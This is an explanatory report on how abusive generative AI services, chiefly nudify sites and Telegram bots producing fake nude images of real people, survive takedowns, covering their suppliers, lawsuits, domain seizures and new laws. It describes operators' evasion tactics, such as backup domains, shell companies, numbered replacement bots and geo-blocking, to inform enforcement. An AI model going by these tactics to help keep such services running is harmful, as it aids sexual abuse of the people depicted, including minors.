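# How abusive generative AI services reorganize to survive deplatforming

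## The parts of an abusive AI service and the ways it can be cut off

An abusive AI service is a business or project whose main use is to produce abuse or crime with generative AI, software that makes new images, text or video on request. Such abuse began before today's models. Reddit users were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and by 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to "undress" photographs of women. Early tools took some skill and gave uneven results. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), published by the US publication Indicator, reports that this changed in 2023, when general-purpose models made it possible to create a fake nude with one photo and an internet connection.

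These services come in three main kinds. A nudify service is a website, app or bot that turns a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Meta sued the Hong Kong operator of one such service, Crush AI, in 2025 for repeatedly getting around Meta's advertising rules, according to RTÉ's *Sextortion scams increase with rise of AI 'nudify' apps*. Other sellers offer chatbots to criminals. In 2023, the maker of WormGPT advertised it on a hacking forum, promising a model that would write fraudulent emails without objection. Resellers sell access to commercial models that they have bought, borrowed or stolen. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service and reselling that access.

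Researchers know far more about nudify services than about the other two, so a nudify sale is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### The path of one sale

The ten busiest sites for making fake nudes received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online abuse and extremism. Search engines sent 25 percent of the visits, links on other websites 16 percent, social networks 3.6 percent and display ads 2.7 percent. Search engines can drop a site from their results, ad sellers can refuse its ads, and social networks can close its accounts. But 52.5 percent of the visits were direct, mostly from people who typed the address or had saved it, and search engines and ad sellers can't stop those visits.

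The storefront is the part of the service a customer sees. If it is a website, a registrar has sold the operator the address, a hosting company stores the pages, and often a third firm relays them to visitors and shields the host from attack. Any of these companies can cancel its service, and a court can order the company that controls the address to hand it over. The suppliers are mostly large, ordinary companies. Santiago Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify sites for Indicator in July 2025 and found that 62 used services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A storefront can also be a phone app, which Apple or Google can delist, or a chat bot, which Telegram can delete.

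The customer then uploads the photo. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) walked through 20 sites in July 2024, recording every screen but making no images. Half of the sites let visitors browse without logging in until they tried to buy or generate something. Twelve of the 20 accepted a Google account as a login. Google can withdraw that option, but customers would then log in with an email address and password. The operator, the person or company that runs the service and keeps most of the money, controls the remaining checks, which are weak. Seven of the 20 sites displayed a notice, before an image was made, that the user must have the pictured person's consent. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the UK in April 2026, two verified that the customer was an adult.

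The photo now goes to the back end, the computers and models that produce the image. The storefront's operator may run these himself or rent them. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold access to their model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, for $20 to $299 a month. One of the five also included an account manager and a marketing plan. A buyer can put a new name and design on top of the API and open a storefront, called a wrapper, without owning a model. A takedown may therefore remove a storefront but leave its back end running and able to supply another.

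Nobody can say how common this is. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian wrote in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that they knew of no study linking nudify storefronts to the models behind them, and the sites themselves rarely name a model. A cloud company that rents out the computers could end the contract if it knew what was running on them. The developer of an open model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, cannot take back copies that people already have.

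The customer pays at this point, if he hasn't already. Eight of the sites in the 2024 study gave a first nudified image free, but blurred or watermarked it so that he would pay for a clean one. The cheapest paid plans averaged 31 cents an image. Card networks, banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and Telegram, through its in-app currency, handle these payments, and any of them can refuse the seller. Refusal is harder than it looks because ISD found that some "pay by card" buttons actually settle in cryptocurrency.

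The commission comes last. If the man followed a link from an affiliate, an outside promoter, the affiliate gets a share of his money, from a quarter to half on the sites that disclosed a rate to Gibson and colleagues. The software that tracks these referrals is often an ordinary commercial product, and its maker can close the account. The affiliate can still take the same followers to a competing service.

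Deplatforming means withdrawing any of these supplies. Whether it hurts the operator depends on how easily they can find another supplier. A choke point is a supplier that many abusive services depend on and that has few substitutes. Cloudflare serves more than half of the sites in ISD's survey, and ISD concludes that action by a few such companies could disrupt a large share of the market. But ISD adds that the standard web software these sites use also lets them move quickly to another provider, so a company that serves most of the market can still be easy to replace.

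### How large the market is, and who counted

Two surveys supply most of the figures for nudify websites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis checked their 85 sites by hand, inspected the source code and used outside traffic data. They reported about 18.5 million visitors a month, which makes sense as the total for all 85 sites, but other publications have presented the figure differently. *The rise of nudifying tools and their threats to children* (2025), from the image-forensics vendor CameraForensics, gives it as the average for each site, which would mean more than 1.5 billion visitors a month in all. *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*, in the magazine Thred, gives it as the total for six months, or about three million a month. That is hard to reconcile with the more than ten million visits that Indicator later counted at ten leading sites in a single month.

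The revenue estimate is looser. The figure usually quoted is up to $36 million a year. RTÉ reported that it is based on an estimate that 18 of the sites took in between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. Doubling the top of that range gives $36.8 million, which is very probably the source of the quoted figure. Doubling the bottom gives $5.2 million. The other 67 sites seem to be left out of the calculation, so the true total for all 85 could be well below the quoted figure or somewhat above it.

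ISD's analysts built a longer list in March 2026. They searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for a fixed set of terms, followed links from the sites they found, collected more links from social media posts, and reviewed each candidate by hand. They found 181 sites with 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, more than nine million of them at the largest site. The traffic figures are estimates modeled by the analytics firm SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The analysts then closely examined 28 sites with relatively high traffic, following the payment pages through to the processor and reading the terms of service for company names. Their findings on these 28 may not apply to smaller sites. For ethical reasons, the analysts made no images and paid no operator.

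The figures of 18.5 million for 2025 and 40.1 million for 2026 do not show that the market doubled in under a year, because ISD's list has more than twice as many sites and a broader definition. It includes face-swap tools, clothes-changing tools, and general image and video editors that lack safeguards against sexual use, so it also counts some people doing ordinary photo editing. ISD's top ten sites drew about 54 million visits a month in the winter of 2025–26, while ten of the top sites on Indicator's list drew a little over ten million in October 2025. Growth in a few months can hardly explain that fivefold gap, which suggests how much the definition matters.

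In an older count, Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, found 24 million visitors to just 34 providers in September 2023. If the three counts were read as a single trend, the market would appear to have shrunk by a quarter and then more than doubled, which probably didn't happen.

Both surveys' visitor totals also exclude Telegram bots, phone apps, general chatbots such as Grok that users have turned to the same purpose, and models that people run on their own computers. If ISD's total simply adds up the visitors to each site, it counts a person who visits three sites as three visitors. Neither total measures the number of buyers or victims.

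### Three yardsticks

Most takedown announcements give the number of addresses seized or accounts closed. Other measures are needed to tell whether abuse fell, and three are enough for most cases. Speed of return is how long the service is unavailable. For a seized website, this is its resurrection time, measured from the seizure until the site returns under a new address. Retained audience is the share of its former visitors that the service gets back. The market total is the amount of activity across all services, including the target.

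The last of these is included because of displacement, which is when activity moves elsewhere instead of decreasing overall. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, so much of the activity continued outside Reddit.

A takedown can sharply reduce one site's audience while barely shrinking the whole market. In a hypothetical market, three nudify sites share a million visitors a month: A has 400,000, B has 350,000 and C has 250,000. The authorities seize A's address. Nine days later A is back under another name, but its old links no longer work and only 100,000 visitors find it. Measured by retained audience, the operation was a clear success, since A lost three quarters of its visitors. But B has grown to 500,000 and C to 370,000, so the three sites together still have 970,000 visitors, only 3 percent fewer than before.

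Real markets are messier, partly because they also grow and shrink without any intervention. If the total would have grown by 4 percent anyway, the 970,000 should be compared with 1.04 million, and the operation looks slightly more effective, with a drop of nearly 7 percent. Estimating that growth requires repeated counts of the same market under the same definition, and few exist. Indicator's follow-up is one such count, and it found that its ten leading sites had 4 percent more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. Over roughly the same period, the main address of Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services, more than doubled its traffic to 1.98 million visits. If Clothoff was one of the ten, most of its gain must have come at the expense of the other nine, and anyone tracking only Clothoff would have mistaken that shift for rapid growth in the whole market.

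### A map of the suppliers

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, computer scientists at Brown University, drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-made sexual images into 11 categories and five roles. The right-hand column gives one intervention they discuss for each role.

| Role | Technologies | One intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; the interfaces through which people use them | Minnesota's 2026 law against nudification websites and apps |
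| Distribution | Channels where people share the images | The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake-making communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | A 2025 letter from 47 state attorneys general to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo |
| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms that host code and models; critical service providers such as cloud and address services | One provider's withdrawal of service, which closed MrDeepFakes in May 2025 |
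| Monetization | Payment processors | A 2025 letter from 47 state attorneys general to card and payment companies |

They argue that each intervention targets one part of the system without regard to the rest, and that the people behind these interventions don't share a vocabulary. Of the 63 state laws they read, five explicitly target whoever supplies the technology. The rest target the individuals who make, request or share the images. Even the laws aimed at suppliers differ. Tennessee's depends on what a tool was designed for and Arkansas's on what someone used it for, so a nudify site that has opened but had no customers might fall under Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

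Restricting one interface can leave the same model available through others, even when a single company runs them all. In January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had made thousands of sexualized images of women and girls, X limited the chatbot's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app.

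The diagnosis fits much of what happens, but Ding and colleagues have not tested it. Their map shows which suppliers are connected but not how strongly, and they leave those connections, and the ripple effects of cutting one, to future work. The map also has no category for affiliates, who appear only briefly under advertising. It covers only sexual images, though criminal chatbots also depend on models, interfaces, service providers and payment processors. An isolated intervention need not fail, either. If one supplier is a choke point, cutting it off alone could do more than a coordinated campaign against ten suppliers that operators can quickly replace.

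## Websites: hosting, backup addresses and court action

When a supplier drops a nudify website, the damage depends on what the site loses. The site needs a domain name, a registrar and a host, and usually a content delivery network, a certificate and a sign-in service. An operator can replace some of these in an afternoon with almost no loss, but losing others also means losing part of the audience.

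### What goes when each supplier goes

A site's domain name is the address that people type or click. A registry, the company that runs an ending such as .com, keeps the master list of names under that ending, and registrars sell the names to the public. When a registrar suspends a name, the address stops working, but the site's files and customer accounts are unaffected and the operator can buy another name at once. The new name doesn't bring the old one's traffic. Direct visitors, who account for more than half of the traffic at the busiest sites, mostly know only the old address, and search engines have to find and rank the new one. If the registry suspends the name, moving to a more tolerant registrar doesn't help, because every registrar sells from the same list.

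A hosting company runs the computers that store a site's pages and accounts, and sometimes its AI model. An operator who has a current copy of the site can move it to another host. Without a copy, the operator may have to shut down permanently, as MrDeepFakes did in May 2025 after a provider withdrew and the site lost data, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

A content delivery network relays a site's pages to visitors and shields its host from attack. It also hides the host from anyone who wants to send the host a complaint. A site that loses this service goes down only until its operator arranges another route for visitors. It may then be slower and easier to attack, and investigators can find its host more easily.

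A site's certificate lets a browser encrypt the connection and confirm that it has reached the right address. Browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid certificate, which would deter many customers who are about to upload a photo and pay. But certificates are easy to replace. Google Trust Services and the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, which issued 88 percent of those in ISD's survey, provide them free and automatically, with little proof of identity.

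A sign-in service lets customers log in with an account they already have elsewhere. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found Google's on 53 of the 85 sites they studied in 2025. Eight of the nine operators that San Francisco has sued, in a case described below, offered it. Losing the Google button makes a nudify site less convenient and perhaps less trusted, since the button makes the site look like any other shop.

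### Two readings of the same concentration

In March 2026, ISD ran an automated survey of its 181 sites, collecting registration records, certificates and other technical data. Cloudflare delivered content for 104 sites and another 28 used Vercel, which hosts the visible part of websites, so nearly three-quarters depended on one of the two firms. In Indicator's 2025 count, Amazon and Cloudflare together had a similar share. Namecheap was the registrar for 65 of ISD's sites, while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar each had about 12 percent.

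ISD describes these firms as ordinary commercial vendors and does not suggest that they knew what these customers were selling. That is fair for any particular site, but Lakatos and Mantzarlis had published their count eight months earlier, so Amazon and Cloudflare could have known about the general problem.

Some of the concentration comes from double counting. Google Trust Services issued certificates for 58 percent of the sites, the same share as Cloudflare. Cloudflare obtains certificates for its customers automatically, and Google is one of the authorities it uses, so the two figures probably reflect a single choice by the operator. The percentages are also shares of sites, not of visitors. The largest site had more than a fifth of the monthly visitors, so a delivery company that served only that site would matter more than one that served fifty small ones.

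ISD accepts that, on these figures, a few firms could disrupt much of the market, but also that operators could quickly move elsewhere. It concludes that lasting disruption would probably need several providers to act together. It tested neither possibility, which would have required a provider to cut the sites off and someone to track what happened next.

Content delivery is more concentrated than domain registration, but Namecheap's 36 percent share may be more useful to an enforcer than Cloudflare's 58 percent. A site that loses Cloudflare can get the same service from another firm and keep its address. Registrars are just as easy to replace, but when one suspends a name, the operator has to start again with an address nobody knows.

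Registrars can also act quickly when they choose to. 404 Media, a technology news site, sent the registrar Hostinger questions about fake nudify sites that researchers believed the Russian crime group Fin7 was using to hack visitors. Hostinger blocked the domains within days. It was the registrar for most of those sites but for only 3 percent of the sites in ISD's survey. Blocking a criminal group's hacking sites is also an easier decision than dropping a paying customer who claims to run a photo editor.

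### Spare addresses and split companies

Operators hold several addresses in case they lose one. Commonly, a site keeps its name and changes only the ending, so users can still recognize and follow it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Top level domain hopping* describes this practice among sites that host abuse images. San Francisco's lawyers listed four addresses for Clothoff that differ only in their endings.

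Operators also move single features to new sites. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), two men in Spain took the "undress" function off their general AI pornography site in or after May 2024 and put it on a new site. They assured customers that functions, prices and personal accounts would stay the same. The complaint gives no reason for the move, but the men could carry over their customers' accounts, which a registrar can't take away.

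ISD also looked for common ownership among the 28 sites it examined closely. It compared favicons, the small icons in browser tabs, and found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator. It found further matches in contact addresses, servers and the company names in terms of service. In one group, nine domains had the same icon and the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. If those nine are one of the 12 groups, the groups contain at least 31 sites, so some must be outside the original 28.

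A shared company name in the terms of service is good evidence that sites have the same operator, and so is a pricing page that sends customers to another site, which ISD also found. A shared icon is weaker evidence, because a buyer who rebrands somebody else's nudify software might keep the original icon. ISD also counts ten domains that share one Vercel IP address, but this shows little because Vercel points many unrelated customers to the same few addresses. The market is probably less fragmented than 181 sites would suggest, but the number of operators is unknown.

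Running several sites also has commercial uses. One operator ran a flagship site, a second site with a similar name, and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at an audience of a different gender or sexual orientation. ISD infers that such portfolios also provide backups in case of takedowns. This is plausible, but a portfolio built only for marketing would look the same from outside.

Registration records rarely help an investigator name the operator. Privacy services hide the owners of 144 of the 181 domains. Many registrars hide a buyer's details by default, so this isn't suspicious in itself, but it slows investigators down. San Francisco sued in August 2024 with many of the owners still unidentified, and it took until March 2025 to name ten defendants.

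Naming a company may not achieve much either. ISD's clearest example is one of the busiest nudify sites in its survey. The business is registered in Belize and in England, where one registration is at a residential address in Norwich, and its terms of service name Estonian law. One company takes the customers' money and another provides the service. According to ISD, an English company makes it easier to process payments, registering in Belize hides the owners, and Estonia has a convenient scheme for running a digital business from abroad. Anyone who wins an order against the company that provides the service still has to find the company that has the money.

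ISD identified 14 companies in its sample, with registrations as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It found none registered in a single country with transparent ownership. Ownership is also unclear for some of the companies San Francisco sued. Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, two Estonian companies sued over different sites, share a registered address in Tallinn and a contact address. They may have the same owner, or they may just use the same company-formation agent.

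### Clothoff after exposure

Clothoff is the best-documented nudify service that kept operating after being exposed. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) placed it in a loose network with three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. The investigators found that Clothoff's sales on the games marketplace G2A appeared as sales of downloadable gaming content. G2A suspended the sellers and said it was reporting them to the authorities in several countries.

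TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that Apple and Google removed the Clothoff app from their stores and most social platforms banned it, but customers could still reach the service on the web and through a Telegram bot. The operators seem to have kept planning for growth. *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* cites a report in the German news magazine Der Spiegel of plans for celebrity-themed campaigns aimed at British, French and Spanish customers.

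Indicator found that visits to Clothoff's main address in October 2025, twenty months after Bellingcat's report, were more than double the monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025. The increase suggests that efforts to take the site down failed, but some of it was recovery rather than growth if the winter of 2024–25 was unusually bad for Clothoff. In March 2025, San Francisco's lawyers told the court that every Clothoff address in their complaint appeared to be unreachable. The main address still averaged several hundred thousand visits a month from December to May, so it may not have been on the city's list, or it may have been down only briefly or only for visitors in California.

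The figures also don't cover the period before February 2024, so they can't show how the exposure affected Clothoff's audience. They do show that one of its addresses still received nearly two million monthly visits after a press investigation, a city lawsuit and removal from the app stores.

Clothoff's ownership is also unclear. San Francisco attributes it to Sol Ecom, a Florida corporation with its main office in Los Angeles, but only "on information and belief", meaning the city believes this but can't yet prove it. A 17-year-old from New Jersey who sued in federal court in October 2025 names a different owner, a British Virgin Islands company called AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, and alleges that a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus, run it. Both attributions could be right if the business has several shell companies.

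The girl alleges that a classmate used Clothoff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude. Her lawyers first sued over the users' conduct but got little information, because the claims included child pornography offenses and people invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. The second suit targets the service and asks the court to make the owners delete all the images and shut it down. The first difficulty, which Indicator expected to be the biggest, is serving the court papers on people in Belarus.

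Clothoff has replied that its service makes it "technically impossible" to create sexual images of children and blocks any attempt to use pictures of minors or of people who haven't consented. According to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, the plaintiff's lawyers say people in Spain used Clothoff in 2023 to make such images of 21 girls aged 11 to 17.

The lawyers in the suit allege that several other nudify services send their requests through Clothoff's API. If this is true, closing Clothoff would also disable those services, which look like its competitors. Seizing only its web address would not, because the other services don't depend on that address.

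### What the San Francisco suit closed

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024).

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue a business for any unlawful or unfair practice. The city lists violations of state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and seeks $2,500 per violation. Victims usually can't tell whom to sue, because fake nudes carry no mark linking them to the site that made them, but the city only has to show what the sites do.

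By March 2025 the complaint covered 22 sites and nine operators, counting the two men in Spain as one. Eleven months later, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Mantzarlis (2026) published an interview with Chiu about the state of the case. The table compares the two accounts.

| Operator, as the city alleges | Sites | Apparently offline, March 2025 | Position, February 2026 |
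|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom, Florida (Clothoff and others) | 7 | 7 | No settlement or expected default mentioned |
| Briver, New Mexico | 2 | 1 | Settled |
| Itai Tech, United Kingdom | 5 | None reported | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex, Estonia | 1 | None reported | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs, Estonia | 1 | 1 | Default judgment expected |
| Resident of Estonia | 1 | 1 | No settlement or expected default mentioned |
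| Two residents of Spain | 2 | 2 | No settlement or expected default mentioned |
| Resident of Illinois | 1 | 1 | Settled |
| Resident of China | 2 | 2 | City still trying to serve him |

The city has given different totals for the sites that have shut down. In early 2025 Chief Deputy City Attorney Yvonne Meré told NBC Bay Area, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that 11 of the targeted sites were "no longer in existence". The March complaint implies 15. In June the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) gave ten, and in February 2026 Chiu gave 11. The figure of 15 is higher at least partly because it includes addresses that the city added after its first filing. The drop from 11 to ten could mean that one site came back, or only that someone counted differently.

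The wording also changed. Meré's sites were described as no longer existing, the June sites as "offline or no longer accessible in California", and Chiu's as shut "at least in California". An operator can meet the second description by blocking Californian visitors and still sell to everyone else. The city hasn't published a breakdown of which sites closed and which only blocked Californians.

Whether a defendant settled seems to have depended on where it was based. Both defendants that settled were in the United States. Briver accepted a permanent injunction against running any such site and paid $100,000, equal to the penalty for 40 violations at the rate the city requested. The three companies heading for default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't answer, are British and Estonian. Sol Ecom is an exception, since it is registered in the United States but had not settled.

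A default judgment against an absent foreign company could still help the city take down its sites. In its complaint, the city also asked the court to order any registrar, registry, host, payment processor or sign-in company that receives notice of the injunction to stop serving the defendants' sites. If the court agrees, the city can send the judgment to those suppliers even if the company never appears in court. Some registrars and registries had already helped take sites down during the investigation. The city wrote in its announcement that "certain" ones had helped, which suggests that others had not. In 2026 Chiu's office also wrote to Apple and Google about apps.

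Nobody has published how many of the 22 sites came back under other names, or where their visitors went. The 16 original sites' 200 million visits average about 33 million a month for the group together. That is far more than Indicator later counted at its ten leading sites and far less than ISD found at its top ten, but the lists differ too much for either comparison to show a trend. Enforcers would have learned more from a simple recheck of the original 16 names from inside and outside California.

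### The June 2026 seizures

In June 2026, the US Justice Department obtained federal warrants to seize the domains of CFake and SOCFake, two sites that published deepfake pornography of famous women. It redirected both addresses to law enforcement notices, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which lets the government take property used to help commit the crime of publishing such images.

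The operation began in Italy, where cyber police alerted the Americans and passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against computer crime. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on June 10 and accused him of being an administrator of CFake. Their investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, along with 200,000 user accounts and four million views a month.

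The authorities seized the addresses and detained a suspected administrator at about the same time, which San Francisco could not do with a defendant in China. This should make the sites less likely to return, provided the man had the only copy of the files and sole control of the accounts, neither of which is known. Apparently no one has published measurements of whether the sites returned or where the four million monthly views went. Researchers have measured how often DDoS-for-hire sites, which sell attacks that flood a target with traffic, return after seizures.

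The case is also a weaker precedent for nudify services than it looks, because CFake published images and the law punishes publication. A nudify site returns the picture to the customer who ordered it, and the customer publishes it. Prosecutors might argue that the site facilitates the customer's crime, but they didn't have to make that argument for the June seizures.

### Bans on the tool

Minnesota's legislature closed that gap by banning the tool itself. Since August 1, 2026, state law has barred apps and websites from letting users "nudify" images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. All but one of the lawmakers voted for it (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

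The first company to challenge Minnesota's ban on AI nudify apps was xAI, the maker of Grok, rather than a business dedicated to making fake nudes. xAI called the law an overbroad ban on speech and said a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. It argued that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire, such as an AI image of two governors as sumo wrestlers. As evidence that it polices its own users, xAI cites 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

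Some people who agree with xAI on this point dislike the company. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology policy site Techdirt, thinks nudify apps deserve contempt but the law is unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the argument. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must normally serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court found that the state's ban on distributing private sexual images without consent passed this test, because the legislature had drawn it narrowly and included exceptions.

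The new law is broader in two ways. Masnick and Moody (2026) note in *nudification* that its definition of intimate parts, taken from the state's sexual assault code, includes the inner thigh, and that it doesn't require the image to be nonconsensual, although press accounts often say it does. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, also thought some of the language went too far. The US Justice Department backed xAI.

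The state replies that punishing users comes too late, because by the time anyone can identify the person who made an image, it has spread, and some copies will stay online permanently. Judge Donovan Frank found the state's approach a direct response to the harm and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. He cited a study of an AI editing tool's first 11 days on a social media site, which estimated that users had made three million photorealistic sexualized images, about 23,000 of them of children.

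On September 4 Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, having already refused in July to stop it from taking effect. He held that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favored the state, and he left the First Amendment question for later. Masnick objected that Frank had faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue.

Consent will be the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Adding a consent requirement would probably make the law easier to defend in court, but it would also give nudify operators an excuse that many already display on their sites. San Francisco's lawyers found that most of the defendants told users to get the pictured person's consent and then accepted any photo. A court could disregard such a notice, but only after an argument about what the operator knew. A narrower fix, such as dropping the inner thigh or exempting obvious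 satire, would meet part of the free-speech objection without giving operators that excuse.

We can learn little from either ruling about sites like Clothoff. xAI has an address, lawyers and a lot of money to lose, and it responds to the court. An anonymous operator may ignore the law or block visitors from Minnesota, and then only suppliers that comply with the law can act against him. Repeatedly checking which nudify sites open from inside the state would show whether operators do either, but no one appears to have done this.

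The United Kingdom has gone further. Its Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, makes it a crime to provide a nudification tool. The Act also makes it an offense to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult or to ask someone else to. An Act's offenses don't always take effect when it passes. The UK's earlier offense of creating such images, from a 2025 Act, took effect only on February 6, 2026, after a separate government order. It is unclear whether ministers have brought the ban on tools into force, and ISD judged in 2026 that its effect remained to be seen. ISD's analysts could reach 163 sites from the UK four weeks before the Act passed, which gives a usable baseline for measuring the ban's effect.

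European Union lawmakers took up a ban on nudify tools in 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, but it is unclear whether the ban binds operators yet. The ten most popular services in ISD's survey were available in the EU when ISD reported in 2026.

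## Telegram bots and resold image generation

Seizing a service's web address does not affect its account on Telegram, a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users. A Telegram bot is an account that a program operates. A customer opens a chat with the bot, chooses from a menu, sends a photo, spends credits and receives a fake nude in reply. ISD's 2026 survey found at least 36 nudify bots. It also found two public channels, with about 74,000 members each, that shared finished images.

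### What Telegram doesn't hold

Telegram provides the bot's account, name and chat window, and often handles payment through its in-app currency, Telegram Stars. The rest of the business is usually elsewhere, according to Jarvis in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, an investigation for the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that studies abuse through public sources. The code that answers customers runs on a computer that the operator owns or rents, and the operator keeps the record of each customer's credits. A model on another machine, which may belong to a different business, generates the images.

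When Telegram deletes a bot, the operator can open another account for free and connect it to the same code, whereas a website operator who loses a domain has to buy a new one. The credits, outside payment routes and image supply can all carry over. The operator does lose the bot's name, its place in search results and any customers who can't find the replacement. The damage from a takedown therefore depends mostly on how many customers the operator loses, and many operators prepare for that loss.

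### How customers find the next bot

CIR studied these preparations for two weeks in June 2026. Its researchers examined public bot menus, channels, old posts, referral messages, linked web pages, payment prompts and the details Telegram displays about each bot. They did not upload photos of people who hadn't consented or make abusive images. One bot they reviewed displayed almost 60,000 monthly users.

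Many of the bots had serial numbers in their names, such as 34, 35 and 36. Jarvis takes these as signs that operators had replaced throwaway bots after takedowns. That is probably right, but the highest number isn't a count of takedowns, because an operator can run several numbered bots at once or start counting from any number.

The bots also sent customers to permanent websites, some of which appeared to direct visitors to a replacement when a bot was down. ISD found bot descriptions that explained what to do after a removal, sometimes with links to backup bots. *Harassment As Infrastructure*, AI Forensics' 2026 study of Italian and Spanish Telegram groups, includes a screenshot of a web page that holds the latest link to one bot.

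A service that has both a website and a Telegram bot can keep its customers through one when Telegram or a registrar acts against the other. To cut the service off, Telegram and the site's suppliers would have to know that the bot and the site belong together and act at about the same time.

CIR found that many of the linked websites were unavailable in the United Kingdom while their Telegram bots still worked there. Jarvis doesn't say whether internet providers or the operators themselves had blocked the sites. If operators blocked the sites to avoid legal trouble but left their bots open to British users, they gave up very little. In every case they tested, CIR's researchers could also open the sites through a VPN, which routes a connection through another country.

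ISD could still open most of its sites from the UK in April, so the blocking CIR found in June could be an early effect of the British ban on nudification tools. But CIR may have looked at different sites, because it started from Telegram bots instead of search engines. It also gives no total for the blocked sites.

CIR recommends that investigators report a bot together with its backup website, its promotional posts and its payment prompts. It also wants platforms to accept reports of repeated phrases and backup addresses, because a report that names only the current bot is out of date as soon as the operator replaces it. Jarvis suggests targeting accounts that advertise several bots at once, which may matter more to the market than any one bot.

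CIR describes its findings as a map of recurring behavior, and they are not a full count of the bots. The researchers saw only public material and the bots that were live in those two weeks. Many older links were already dead. Some must have led to bots that came back under another name, but others may have belonged to operators who gave up. The review shows how services return after a takedown, but not how often they fail to return.

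### Many storefronts on one back end

Like a wrapper website, a bot can send the customer's photo through an API to a larger nudify service and deliver the result in the chat. Jarvis thinks some operators are mainly resellers of this kind, but describes this as a plausible commercial pattern that CIR has not proved for every bot.

Resellers charge in credits, which obscures the price per picture, and keep the difference between what customers pay and what the supplier charges. ISD found that bots' prices generally started at about $1 for an image or video. At that price, about 300 sales would cover a month of the most expensive API plan in the 2024 survey of 20 nudify sites, before payment fees and assuming the plan allowed that many images. A bot with tens of thousands of monthly users could make that many sales in days, so it could be profitable even if Telegram deleted it within the month.

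Evidence of this trade dates to at least 2024, when five of those 20 sites offered API access. The New Jersey lawsuit against Clothoff contains a similar allegation. ISD also found people reselling access to image generation through creator platforms such as Patreon. This evidence doesn't show how many Telegram bots are resellers or how many suppliers they use.

Patane's Graphika report *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, which tracked the market from August 2025 to March 2026, found that sites inviting visitors to "become a partner" were recruiting affiliates. These invitations are therefore not evidence of reselling, because affiliates only send customers to someone else's storefront. If the supplier is shut down, affiliates lose income, while resellers can no longer provide images to their own customers.

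Outsiders have to infer who supplies whom. Jarvis lists signs that separate bots may share a supplier: the same menus, price tiers, error messages, watermarks or gallery layouts, and the same new features. CIR treats all of them as leads. Programmers publish ready-made bot code, so unrelated sellers can have the same menu. Sellers also copy each other's prices. Unrelated operators may get similar pictures and identical errors if they run the same free model on the same hosted software.

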